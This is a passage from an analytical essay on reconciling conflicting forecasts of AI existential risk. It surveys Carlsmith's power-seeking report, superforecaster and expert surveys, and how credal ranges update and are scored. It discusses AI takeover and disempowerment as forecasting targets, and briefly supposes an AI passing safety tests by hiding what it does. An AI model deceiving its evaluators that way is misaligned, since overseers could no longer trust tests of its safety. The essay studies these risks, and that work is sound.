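| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 90% | 431% |
| Alignment difficulty: a version that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than one people want to use | 40% | 58% | 278% |
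| High-impact failures: power-seeking AI does over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 120% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 24% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 192% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.21% | |
| Stated overall figure | 5% | 1% | |

Carlsmith's estimates are consistent with each other, but the superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is 4.8 times the product of their probabilities for the six steps. Other routes to catastrophe can't explain the difference, because the 1% was their estimate that all six steps would come true.

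Suppose one person had given all seven of the superforecasters' figures. Only two changes to a single figure would make them consistent: lowering the overall figure to 0.2%, or raising the disempowerment step from 5% to about 24%. Changing any other step alone would mean raising it above 100%. The range for the overall figure would therefore be 0.2% to 1%.

In the running example, the direct estimate was below the product, and lowering any one of the steps could fix the conflict because any probability can fall by a factor of four. Here, a step would have to rise by a factor of 4.8, which is possible only if it starts below 21%. When the overall figure is too high for the steps, changing only one step therefore puts the whole correction on the smallest, even if the forecaster has more doubts about another. Allowing two changes avoids this. For example, raising high-impact failures to 60%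 and the catastrophe step to 80% would bring the product to 1% without changing the 5%. The range for the overall figure would still be 0.2% to 1%.

However, perhaps no superforecaster held all seven of these numbers, since medians can conflict even when each forecaster is coherent. The median overall probability can exceed the product of the step medians if forecasters doubt different steps. For example, one forecaster might give two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, another 0.2 and 0.9, and a third 0.2 for both. The step medians then multiply to 0.04, but the median overall probability is 0.18.

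Some of the gap may also come from individuals whose own estimates are inconsistent. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their estimates for each step gave a significantly different answer from estimating the whole directly, and in which direction. The question was motivated by concern about the multiple-stage fallacy. People who multiply many steps may get too low a result because they don't fully imagine the earlier steps being true when they estimate a later one, or because they avoid probabilities close to 100%. Someone affected by this would give a direct estimate above the product, and the medians differ in the same direction.

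The right way to find the superforecasters' range would be to make each person's numbers consistent separately, then describe how the individual ranges vary. This would still require care with definitions. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts, for two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them after they distorted a median. The two sets may not have conflicted, since they were for different questions.

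Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The superforecasters gave a 40% probability of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Someone who held both estimates would have to give catastrophe by 2200 a probability of at least 2.4%. That is compatible with 1% by 2070, because the later deadline allows another 130 years in which a catastrophe could happen. Someone who ignored the dates and combined all the figures would report a range of 0.2% to 2.4%, more than twice as wide as the conflict justifies.

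The 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with the 80% for Carlsmith's first step. Carlsmith considers them technically compatible, because the report's threshold differs from AGI, but questions whether the difference is large enough to explain the gap. If the two thresholds were the same, a forecaster would have to change at least one number. Lowering the 80% to 40% would halve the product of the six steps to 0.1%, and raising the 40% to 80% would double the minimum for catastrophe by 2200 to 4.8%.

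### Reviewers whose numbers mostly fit

Twelve people had reviewed Carlsmith's report before the superforecasters did. Nine of them gave a probability for each of the six steps and an overall probability of doom by 2070, so each reviewer's numbers can be checked for consistency.

| Reviewer | Product of the steps | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
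| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

The first eight are already consistent, so the method reduces each range to a single point. A range this narrow does not show confidence. The figures agree so closely that most reviewers probably calculated the overall probability by multiplying the steps, without estimating it separately. Any forecaster can get a range of zero width this way. Comparing the product with a direct estimate, as the superforecasters did, is a harder test.

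Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, is the exception. The reviewers didn't have to derive their overall figures from the six steps, so his overall estimate of 65% is coherent if other routes to catastrophe account for the 21 percentage points that the steps don't. His numbers give a 56% chance that at least one step fails, and catastrophe would have to happen in 38% of those cases, which is a high share. Eli Lifland gave 30% to the six steps and about 35% to 40% to any existential catastrophe involving AI, which implies a chance of only 7% to 14% when at least one step fails.

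Kokotajlo also mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone who thinks multiplication has biased their answer downward has a reason to trust the direct estimate, and should raise the probabilities of the steps instead of reporting a range. If the 65% had been for the six steps alone, and nothing favored either figure, the range would run from 44% to 65%. Lowering the 65% would be the only way to make the estimates consistent by changing one number, because even the smallest step, at 75%, would have to rise to 112%.

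### AI researchers who answered different questions

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% from AI advances and 10% from loss of control of AI. These medians came from different groups of respondents, so they don't show that any individual was inconsistent. If one person had given both, there would be two simple ways to make them consistent, raising the 5% to 10% or lowering the 10% to 5%. Either way, both events get the same probability, from 5% to 10%, which implies zero probability that AI causes such an outcome while people remain in control of it.

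Katja Grace, who leads the survey, draws a firmer conclusion from the separate groups in *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods. Grace points out that the groups are random samples of one population, so their answers can be combined. A third group gave a median of 5% to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and Grace infers that researchers put the risk over all time at 5% or more. The inference is sound, but the same reasoning applies to the 10%. If researchers give 10% to catastrophe through loss of control, they should give at least 10% to catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, yet the group that answered that question gave 5%. An estimate of at least 5% holds however the answers are made consistent, but an estimate of at least 10% requires trusting the narrower question over the broader one.

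Another pair of answers comes closer to showing that individuals contradicted themselves. Nearly all the respondents also divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task, assuming that somebody builds it. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes (for example, human extinction). A random half of the same people also answered a question about how likely AI advances are to cause extinction or disempowerment, and they gave an average of 16.2%. Sampling can't easily explain the difference. Extremely bad outcomes seem to include extinction and disempowerment, and assuming that very capable AI exists shouldn't make them less likely, so the first average should be at least as high as the second.

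Some respondents therefore probably gave two inconsistent probabilities. Their answers may be consistent if they thought disempowerment could be less than extremely bad, or if they expected weaker AI to be the greater danger. The format may also matter, since dividing 100% among several outcomes could lower the probability given to each. Whichever explanation is right, the average would range from 9% to about 16%.

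### The same event in two formats

A much wider conflict comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. Its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% probability to human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% to extinction from AI.

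In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first showed them the odds of ten other events, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The often-quoted contrast between 5% and 1 in 15 million refers to extinction from any cause. For AI alone, the estimates differ by a factor of 600,000.

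If one person held both views about AI, they could become consistent by keeping either the 2% or the 1 in 30 million, and the range would cover everything between. No compromise would be much use, since the ordinary average is about 1% and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 39,000. A better conclusion is that many of these people had no settled opinion before the question prompted one.

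The follow-up both changed the format and included a list of examples, so it doesn't show which change lowered the answers. Readers disagreed about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One thought that people associate percentages with ordinary events and odds with lotteries. Another suspected the list of rare events and suggested repeating the test with the same examples written as percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, because most had already formed views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. The first reader replied that the effect could be much smaller than a factor of a million and still matter, since even a thousandfold drop in the experts' estimates would change how people think about the risk.

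Grace doubts that the AI researchers' 5% reflects a belief in a tiny probability. A researcher who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would have written 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant something minuscule. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI, and have presumably come across other small risks since, give similar or slightly higher figures. Grace also points out that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. These are good reasons not to assume that the factor of 600,000 applies to experts, though only a test on experts would measure how much the format affects their answers.

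### Numbers that change with time

Paul Christiano's answers of 33%, 50% and 66% on different days span a much narrower range. He asked readers to treat his estimates as having half a significant figure. If his 22% estimate for an AI takeover is as rough as those daily answers, which vary by a factor of about 1.41 either way, it means roughly 16% to 31%. That range comes from imprecision, so the estimate needs no repair.

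A reader who answered Christiano's post gave 31% to doom and 36% to things going fine, and set aside 33% for futures that fit none of their categories. If all of that 33% could be doom or none of it, the probability of doom ranges from 31% to 64%. This range is about as wide as Christiano's daily variation, but the reader couldn't narrow it by being more consistent from day to day. They would need a better idea of what belongs in the missing categories.

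Hearing an argument can also change people's estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares had put the probability of doom by 2070 above 77%. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

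That jump overstates how far most of them moved. They chose among seven bins, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and each median is the midpoint of a bin. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same bin, 29 went up and 6 went down. Someone who went from 50% to 70% after hearing a new argument has revised a belief, so the two figures don't conflict and don't need to be reported as a range. But it might be worth keeping both if the person suspects that the setting influenced them more than the argument did. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk.

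The audience's starting median was ten times the AI researchers' 5%, though the questions were closely related. People who choose to attend such a talk are likely to be worried already. The Harvard version also included an assumption missing from the researchers' question, that AI companies go "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the two medians are not answers to the same question.

### Surveys and public figures in 2025 and 2026

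Missing probabilities can widen a range even when all the stated ones are consistent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel, the median expert gave a 2% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity, if AI progress by 2030 is slow. The figure was 10% if progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The overall probability also depends on how likely each speed is. If a person held both figures and thought intermediate speeds carried intermediate risks, their overall probability could be anything from 2% to 10%. If they also gave slow and rapid progress a 50% probability each, it would be 6%.

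Other surveys differ mainly because they reach different people. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% probability to the extinction or near-extinction of humanity by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that.

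*The Economics of p(doom)* lists the Metaculus users' estimate alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in six, of which AI accounts for 10 percentage points, and describes both as the probability of extinction by 2100. Ord estimated the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disasters that leave people alive, over the following hundred years. Some of the gap between the two estimates comes from this difference, and adjusting estimates to make them consistent should not remove that part of the gap.

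Some of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. It also found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. If unfamiliarity with AI safety explains some of the disagreement, reading about it might bring some experts closer together.

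The median AI expert in the tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side much. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views. Several participants instead blamed the setting, recalling hastily written notes, feedback that took more than a week to arrive and a comment-thread format unsuited to hard questions. About half of the experts dropped out. The failure to converge is therefore weaker evidence of deep disagreement than four months of debate would suggest.

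Public figures rarely say what their ranges mean. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a risk as high as 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton's range could reflect thin evidence, conflicting arguments, or an estimate that changes from day to day. Musk gives only an upper end, and Evan Hubinger only a lower one ("more than 10%"). The four also describe different events, so the spread from 10% to 25% doesn't measure their disagreement, and none of them has defended it as a range.

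Estimates that look far apart can nearly agree once they are converted to the same outcome. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal human extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. However, Greenblatt allows up to 300 years for the extinction to happen, while Hubinger's estimate covers a single decade.

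### What makes a range wide

The table gives the width of each range in percentage points and as the ratio of its highest value to its lowest. When the numbers come from a group, the range is calculated as if one person held all of them.

| Estimates | Kind of conflict | Range | Points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of Carlsmith's reviewers | None within each person | A single figure each | About 0 | About 1 |
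| Kokotajlo, if the six steps were the only route | Within one person | 44% to 65% | 21 | 1.5 |
| AI researchers, extremely bad outcomes against extinction or disempowerment | Probably within some people | 9% to 16% | 7 | 1.8 |
| AI researchers, loss of control against all AI advances | Between random groups | 5% to 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Christiano on different days | One person at different times | 33% to 66% | 33 | 2 |
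| Superforecasters on Carlsmith's steps | Between medians | 0.2% to 1% | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Expert panel, slow against rapid progress | None, but a probability is missing | 2% to 10% | 8 | 5 |
| Carlsmith's steps, with other routes left open | None, but a probability is missing | 5% to nearly 100% | 95 | 20 |
| College graduates on extinction from AI | Between formats, in one sample | 0.000003% to 2% | 2 | 600,000 |
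| Carlsmith's twelve reviewers together | Between people | 0.00002% to over 77% | 77 | 4 million |

The widest range for a single person's view, in percentage points, comes from consistent estimates. As in the running example, Carlsmith's steps don't limit the risk from other routes to catastrophe, so the total risk from AI could be anything from 5% to nearly 100%. If Carlsmith shared Lifland's view that other routes lead to catastrophe in 7% to 14% of the cases where the six steps don't all happen, the total would be between about 12% and 19%.

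Small probabilities make ranges look narrow in percentage points and wide as ratios. The superforecasters' range spans 0.8 points, less than the rounding in Christiano's estimates, but its top is nearly five times its bottom. The tournament shows the same pattern between groups. For extinction from AI by 2030, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters', at 0.02% against 0.0001%. The ratio was 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100, although the gap grew from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Changing a small step by a few points can also change the product by a large ratio. If the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment could as easily have been 3% or 8%, the product of their steps would run from 0.13% to 0.33%, even before comparing it with their overall figure.

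Question format can affect the estimate for each step as well as the total. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave the automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2116. These dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Wording also affected answers to the question about tasks. Researchers who named a year for each of several probabilities reached 50% in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached it in 34. A forecaster whose first step is the arrival of such AI by 2050 could therefore start with a probability above or below one half, depending on the wording. Most published estimates come from a single wording, so making them consistent doesn't capture this variation. Forecasters can include it by answering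 each question in two formats, some days apart, and treating both answers as stated judgments.

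## Whether a range can learn from evidence and be scored

A forecaster who reports a 2% to 8% probability of AI catastrophe can expect critics to object that the range will never narrow and that nothing could show it to be wrong. If both objections were true, the range would tell readers very little. Whether they are true depends on how the forecaster updates the distributions behind the range, and on the probabilities those distributions give to events well before any catastrophe.

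### Updating each distribution separately

The usual way to update a credal set is to replace each probability in every distribution with the conditional probability given the new evidence. In the running example, suppose again that catastrophe can come only through misaligned transformative AI. The table shows what happens to the four single repairs if transformative AI arrives (T) and then proves to be misaligned (M).

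| Number changed in the repair | P(T) beforehand | P(D) at first | P(D) after T | P(D) after T and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(D) | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| P(T) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| P(M given T) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| P(D given T and M) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.0625 |

The range moves with the evidence, rising to between 0.025 and 0.10 after T and to between 0.0625 and 0.25 after M. It falls to zero if transformative AI doesn't arrive by the date, or arrives and is aligned. But as long as each step comes true, the top of the range stays four times the bottom. The repair that raises P(D) and the repair that lowers the last step give T and M the same probabilities, so neither event is evidence for one repair over the other.

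The second row looks wrong because that repair gave transformative AI a probability of only 0.2, yet after T it counts as much as the three that gave 0.8. Ordinary updating removes a distribution only if that distribution gave the evidence a probability of zero. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates this with an urn of balls in unknown proportions. If the set has one distribution for every possible proportion, drawing a red ball removes only the distribution on which red was impossible, and drawing red a thousand more times removes no others.

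*Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) proves that no experiment with finitely many outcomes can put the new range inside the old one after every outcome. This is because the probability a distribution gives an event now is an average of the probabilities it would give after each outcome. So P(D) can't rise after every outcome in the repairs that set it at 0.02, or fall after every outcome in the repair that sets it at 0.08.

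That is less damaging than it sounds, because a range can narrow as evidence shifts it. Suppose an observation is 1,000 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and every repair uses that figure. The range of 0.02 to 0.08 then becomes 0.95 to 0.99. Strong evidence narrows the range when every repair gives it the same weight, but the arrival of transformative AI isn't evidence of that kind.

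### Removing or discounting poor predictors

The forecaster can instead drop the distributions that predicted badly. Under a rule called the alpha-cut, the forecaster picks a number alpha between 0 and 1 and keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence at least alpha times the highest probability any of them gave it. Suppose transformative AI arrives, and the two repairs had given it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With an alpha of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.4, so the forecaster drops the repair that gave it 0.2.

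This removes the oddity without narrowing the range, because the repair that raises P(D) also gives 0.10 after T. If M also happens, the cut removes the repair that lowered P(M given T). The two remaining repairs still give 0.0625 and 0.25.

The forecaster also has to choose alpha. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), which applies the rule in machine learning, gives the example of a fair coin that lands heads six times in ten. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads fits this result best, and a fair coin makes the result about 82% as likely. An alpha of 0.9 therefore excludes the correct probability of 0.5. Lowering alpha to 0.8 keeps it but also includes more incorrect probabilities.

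Seamus Bradley, in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, points out that the result can also depend on whether the forecaster considers observations one at a time or together. Suppose a distribution gives each of two observations 0.6 times the probability that the best predictor gives it. The distribution passes a cut at 0.5 after each observation, but it fails a single cut applied to both, because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36.

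More seriously, the alpha-cut can lead to a sure loss. In an example that Bradley credits to the statistician Marco Cattaneo, a fair coin decides which of two 100-ticket lotteries someone will draw from. Heads means a fair lottery, and tails means one you know nothing about. Before the toss, you pay 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the coin lands heads. You then hear that the winning number is 37. The distributions in your set that best predicted this result are those that made the unknown lottery almost certain to produce 37, so an alpha of 0.5 keeps only distributions that now make tails at least 98% likely. You therefore pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the coin landed tails. You have now spent $1.40 to win exactly $1, and the same would have happened with any other number. The rule fails here because it favors distributions that fit the result only in hindsight.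 A small enough alpha prevents the loss in this lottery, and Bradley guesses that one usually exists when the number of outcomes is finite.

In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) compare the alpha-cut with its rivals and conclude that it has problems representing ignorance, avoiding sure losses and supporting good decisions. They also describe earlier simulations in which players bet a thousand times in a row on a coin of unknown bias, seeing four more tosses before each bet. A player with one precise distribution, spread evenly over the possible biases, did at least as well as every rival tested, including players who used credal sets. This result counts against using ranges for events that repeat, but it is less relevant to AI catastrophe, which has no earlier cases to learn from.

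A gentler remedy keeps every distribution but weights each by how well it has predicted. If the best predictor always has weight 1, then after T the repair with a P(T) of 0.2 drops to 0.25, and the others stay at 1. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities* (2012) shows that the order of the evidence does not affect these weights. It also warns that the method suits only a stable process, and would mislead if each toss used a coin with a different bias. AI development is not obviously stable, since a distribution that predicts today's systems well may do poorly on quite different ones.

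The weights alone don't narrow the range. If the forecaster starts with equal weights, treats the weights as probabilities and averages over the range, P(D) after T is 0.054. This replaces the range with a single number that depends on the starting weights.

### When learning widens a range

A range sometimes widens whatever the result of an observation, which is known as dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates this with a painted coin, and the version here uses the forecaster's own numbers. A friend who knows whether T is true paints over the designs on a fair coin, then writes whichever of "T" and "not T" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "T" showing.

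Before you looked at the coin, the probability of heads was 0.5 under every repair. The coin came up "T", and that side is heads exactly when T is true, so the probability of heads is now P(T), which runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If "not T" had come up, the probability of heads would be 1 minus P(T), which has the same range. In White's original version, you know nothing about the claim on the coin, so the probability of heads widens from 0.5 to the full interval from 0 to 1.

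White finds this absurd, because seeing the label seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the label is irrelevant only to someone who gives the claim T a probability of exactly 0.5. For anyone else it is evidence, and whether it favours heads or tails depends on the repair. People with different precise opinions about T would disagree about heads after seeing the coin, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

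White also argues that if you know your range will be 0.2 to 0.8 whatever you see, you should adopt it now. But each repair's place in that range depends on what you see. The repair with a P(T) of 0.2 gives heads 0.2 if "T" comes up and 0.8 if "not T" does, while the other three do the reverse. Beforehand, each averages 0.5. I. J. Good proved that a person with precise probabilities never expects to make worse choices after looking at free evidence. Dilation breaks this guarantee. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, argues that rational people with ranges still value evidence in another sense, because they defer to their better-informed selves.

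These replies seem good enough to make dilation tolerable, but one problem remains, which is that an exact figure can hide a disagreement. Suppose the forecaster decides that any repair must keep the overall estimate of 0.02, which leaves the three repairs that lower a step. P(D) is then exactly 0.02. When T happens, the probability of D becomes a range from 0.025 to 0.10, because the three repairs reach the same total through different step probabilities.

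A range built from conflicting judgments can dilate when the interpretation of an observation depends on the judgments in dispute. For example, an AI system may pass a safety test because it is aligned or because it has learned to hide what it is doing. If the forecaster's distributions disagree about which explanation is more likely, the range can widen whether the system passes or fails.

### When a range never moves

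Ordinary updating on evidence leaves a range from 0 to 1 unchanged, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A probability of 0.5 rises to 0.91, but one of 0.001 rises only to 0.01. Every value between 0 and 1 is reached from some starting probability, so the updated range still runs from 0 to 1.

Peter Walley accepted this failure to learn as the proper result of claiming to know nothing. Susanna Rinard concludes instead that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) shows that the problem is not limited to total ignorance. For a coin of unknown bias, the range might come from a set of distributions that each start with some probability of heads and move toward the observed frequency at different speeds. Every distribution eventually approaches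 that frequency. But if there is no limit on how slowly they can move, then after any number of tosses some have hardly moved, and the range still covers almost everything.

The solution is to limit how slowly the distributions in the set respond to evidence. If none of them gives its starting estimate more weight than two tosses, then six heads in ten give a range of 0.50 to 0.67, and sixty in a hundred give 0.59 to 0.61. This works well for coins. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia remains a widespread problem for people who admit every distribution compatible with their evidence, since evidence alone rarely rules out the slowest ones.

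For the most part, evidence can move the forecaster's range, because its ends came from definite judgments. Evidence that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not raises the range from 0.02–0.08 to 0.17–0.47. The spread between public figures is much harder to move. Raising an estimate like Yann LeCun's 0.01% to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, and lowering one like Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% to even odds would take a ratio of about 1,000 in the other direction.

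The main problem comes from estimates the forecaster left out. Suppose the forecaster keeps all three step estimates but gives none for other routes to catastrophe, and transformative AI then arrives and turns out to be aligned. This should be good news, but the range for P(D) widens to 0 to 1 and stays there, because the forecaster never said how likely catastrophe is in that case. If the forecaster caps the probability of catastrophe without misaligned transformative AI at 0.05, the top of the range falls to about 0.07. The bottom stays at 0, however, and no later evidence can raise a probability of 0. Anyone who thinks other routes are possible should therefore give them a minimum above 0 as well as a maximum.

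### Observations that could separate the repairs

An observation can favor one repair over another only if the two repairs give it different probabilities. The four original numbers don't cover near-term events, so the forecaster has to add probabilities for those events under each repair, preferably before they happen. Otherwise the forecaster can easily decide afterwards that a favorite repair had given them high probabilities.

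Milestones in AI capability bear on P(T). Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.75 that AI systems will be doing all of a leading AI company's research by 2029 if transformative AI is going to arrive by the date in question, and 0.25 if it isn't. The milestone then has a probability of 0.65 under the repairs with a P(T) of 0.8, and 0.35 under the repair with a P(T) of 0.2. If the milestone happens, P(D) runs from 0.023 to 0.092. If it doesn't, P(D) runs from 0.008 to 0.057, and the top is now about seven times the bottom. One milestone is some evidence about how soon transformative AI will come, but it doesn't settle the conflict.

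Incidents with existing AI systems could narrow the range more. Suppose the forecaster thinks that the share of serious incidents that get out of hand is about the same as P(D given T and M), and that ten unrelated incidents occur over the next few years. The probability that people contain all ten is 0.52 under the repair that lowers the last step to 0.0625, and 0.056 under the other three. If people do contain all ten, a cut at 0.2 removes those three and leaves a P(D) of 0.02. A forecaster who also allows shared corrections would keep some with a last step of up to 0.20, so P(D) could still be as high as 0.065.

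If three of the ten get out of hand, the evidence counts against the repair with the low last step instead. But the range remains 0.02 to 0.08, since the repairs that lower P(T) or P(M given T) also give 0.02. Reaching 0.08 would take evidence for all three steps, but evidence against any one of them could lower the range. All this depends on comparing today's incidents to a catastrophe, and that comparison might be worthless for a more capable system. Tests of how often AI systems pursue unintended goals could also inform P(M given T), with the same weakness.

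The forecaster has a different kind of reason for the 0.02, which is that confident predictions of catastrophe have nearly always failed. The forecaster could check whether people who expect an AI catastrophe make accurate short-term predictions. If they do, those past failures become less relevant, and the forecaster has a reason, independent of any rule for updating sets, to withdraw the 0.02.

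### Rewarding an honest range

A single event can't refute a range of 2% to 8%, but it can't refute a forecast of exactly 5% either. Both can be tested over many forecasts. If someone gives 2% to 8% to each of a thousand unrelated events and three hundred of them happen, the range was wrong.

The harder problem is to score ranges in a way that rewards honest reports. De Finetti's squared penalty does this for single probabilities. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and a larger penalty from any other report, such as 0.30 from reporting 1. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper.

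Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, look for a strictly proper score for ranges. Their first attempt applies the squared-error penalty to whichever end of the range is closer to the truth. A range of 0 to 1 then never incurs a penalty, so no other report can beat it. Adding the width of the range to the penalty makes it too harsh on wide ranges. An honest report of 0.25 to 0.75 then receives a penalty of 0.5625 whatever happens, while a report of exactly 0.5 receives 0.25. They prove that no continuous score expressed as a single number is strictly proper for ranges.

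The same incentive applies to the forecaster's four repairs. Suppose a tournament scored them by the average of their squared penalties. The penalty would be 0.9319 if catastrophe happens and 0.0019 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.035, the plain average of the four, would give a penalty of 0.9312 or 0.0012, which is lower in both cases.

Seidenfeld and colleagues found a way to elicit honest ranges by using two separate scores. The first depends only on the lower end of the range and adds an extra penalty of 1 if the event doesn't happen. For a cautious forecaster, who judges each report by its worst expected penalty, the worst case is then the lowest probability in the set, so the best strategy is to report that probability truthfully. The second score adds the extra penalty if the event does happen, and elicits the upper end in the same way. The two scores can't be added together, because a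 report of 0.5 would then get a total penalty of 1.5, while an honest report of 0 to 1 would get 2. Instead, the second score can only break ties on the first. It is hard to imagine a forecasting tournament run like this, and the proof also assumes that forecasters are cautious in this particular way.

In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) uses a similar result to argue that if accuracy is a number between 0 and 1, then for any range for a coin's landing heads, some exact probability is equally accurate however the coin lands. The accuracy of exact probabilities varies smoothly from 0 to 1, so some exact probability is as accurate as the range if the coin lands heads. If the two differed in accuracy when it lands tails, one would be better in that case and no worse in the other. Nobody could then be required to hold the less accurate one, which contradicts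 the view of defenders of ranges that evidence can require any coherent state.

Using a looser measure of accuracy instead of a number doesn't help with a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.95. If accuracy depends only on the probabilities and on which claims are true, that range is equally accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so is 0.5. By the same reasoning, neither can be more accurate than the other. Schoenfield concludes that if evidence ever requires a range, the reason can't be accuracy. Even permitting such ranges is a problem for anyone who explains all rational belief by accuracy, because 0.5 would then be optional for a coin known to be fair. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, likewise argue that James Joyce can't keep both his accuracy-based account of rational belief and his defense of ranges.

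This is a serious result for Joyce, but the forecaster never claimed that the range was more accurate than every single number. They adopted it because they had no reason to prefer one repair. Schoenfield proves that a matching number exists for each measure of accuracy, but the number can differ between measures, so someone who wants to report a matching number must first choose a measure.

Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, raise the related worry that standard accuracy-based accounts let people switch between exact probabilities and ranges at will, without new evidence. On their alternative account, moving arbitrarily from an exact probability to a range is always irrational, but the reverse can be rational. The forecaster's move to a range wasn't arbitrary, since the conflict gave a reason for it. But if their account is right, someone who later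 settles on 0.03 for convenience isn't necessarily making a mistake.

A forecaster can publish what each repair implies for near-term events and score the repairs separately, rather than scoring the range as a whole. If transformative AI arrives, the repair that gave it 0.2 gets a squared penalty of 0.64, and the other three get 0.04 each. Readers can then see which of the forecaster's opinions has done badly, even though the range for catastrophe has hardly changed.

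## How to choose when the probability is a range

A forecaster with one probability of AI catastrophe can multiply it by the size of the loss to see whether a precaution is worth its price. With a range of 0.02 to 0.08, the forecaster has to do this for every value. If the answer is the same throughout, the range is as good a guide as a single number. If it isn't, the forecaster needs a rule for choosing, and philosophers and statisticians have proposed several that lead to different decisions.

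### One safeguard at three prices

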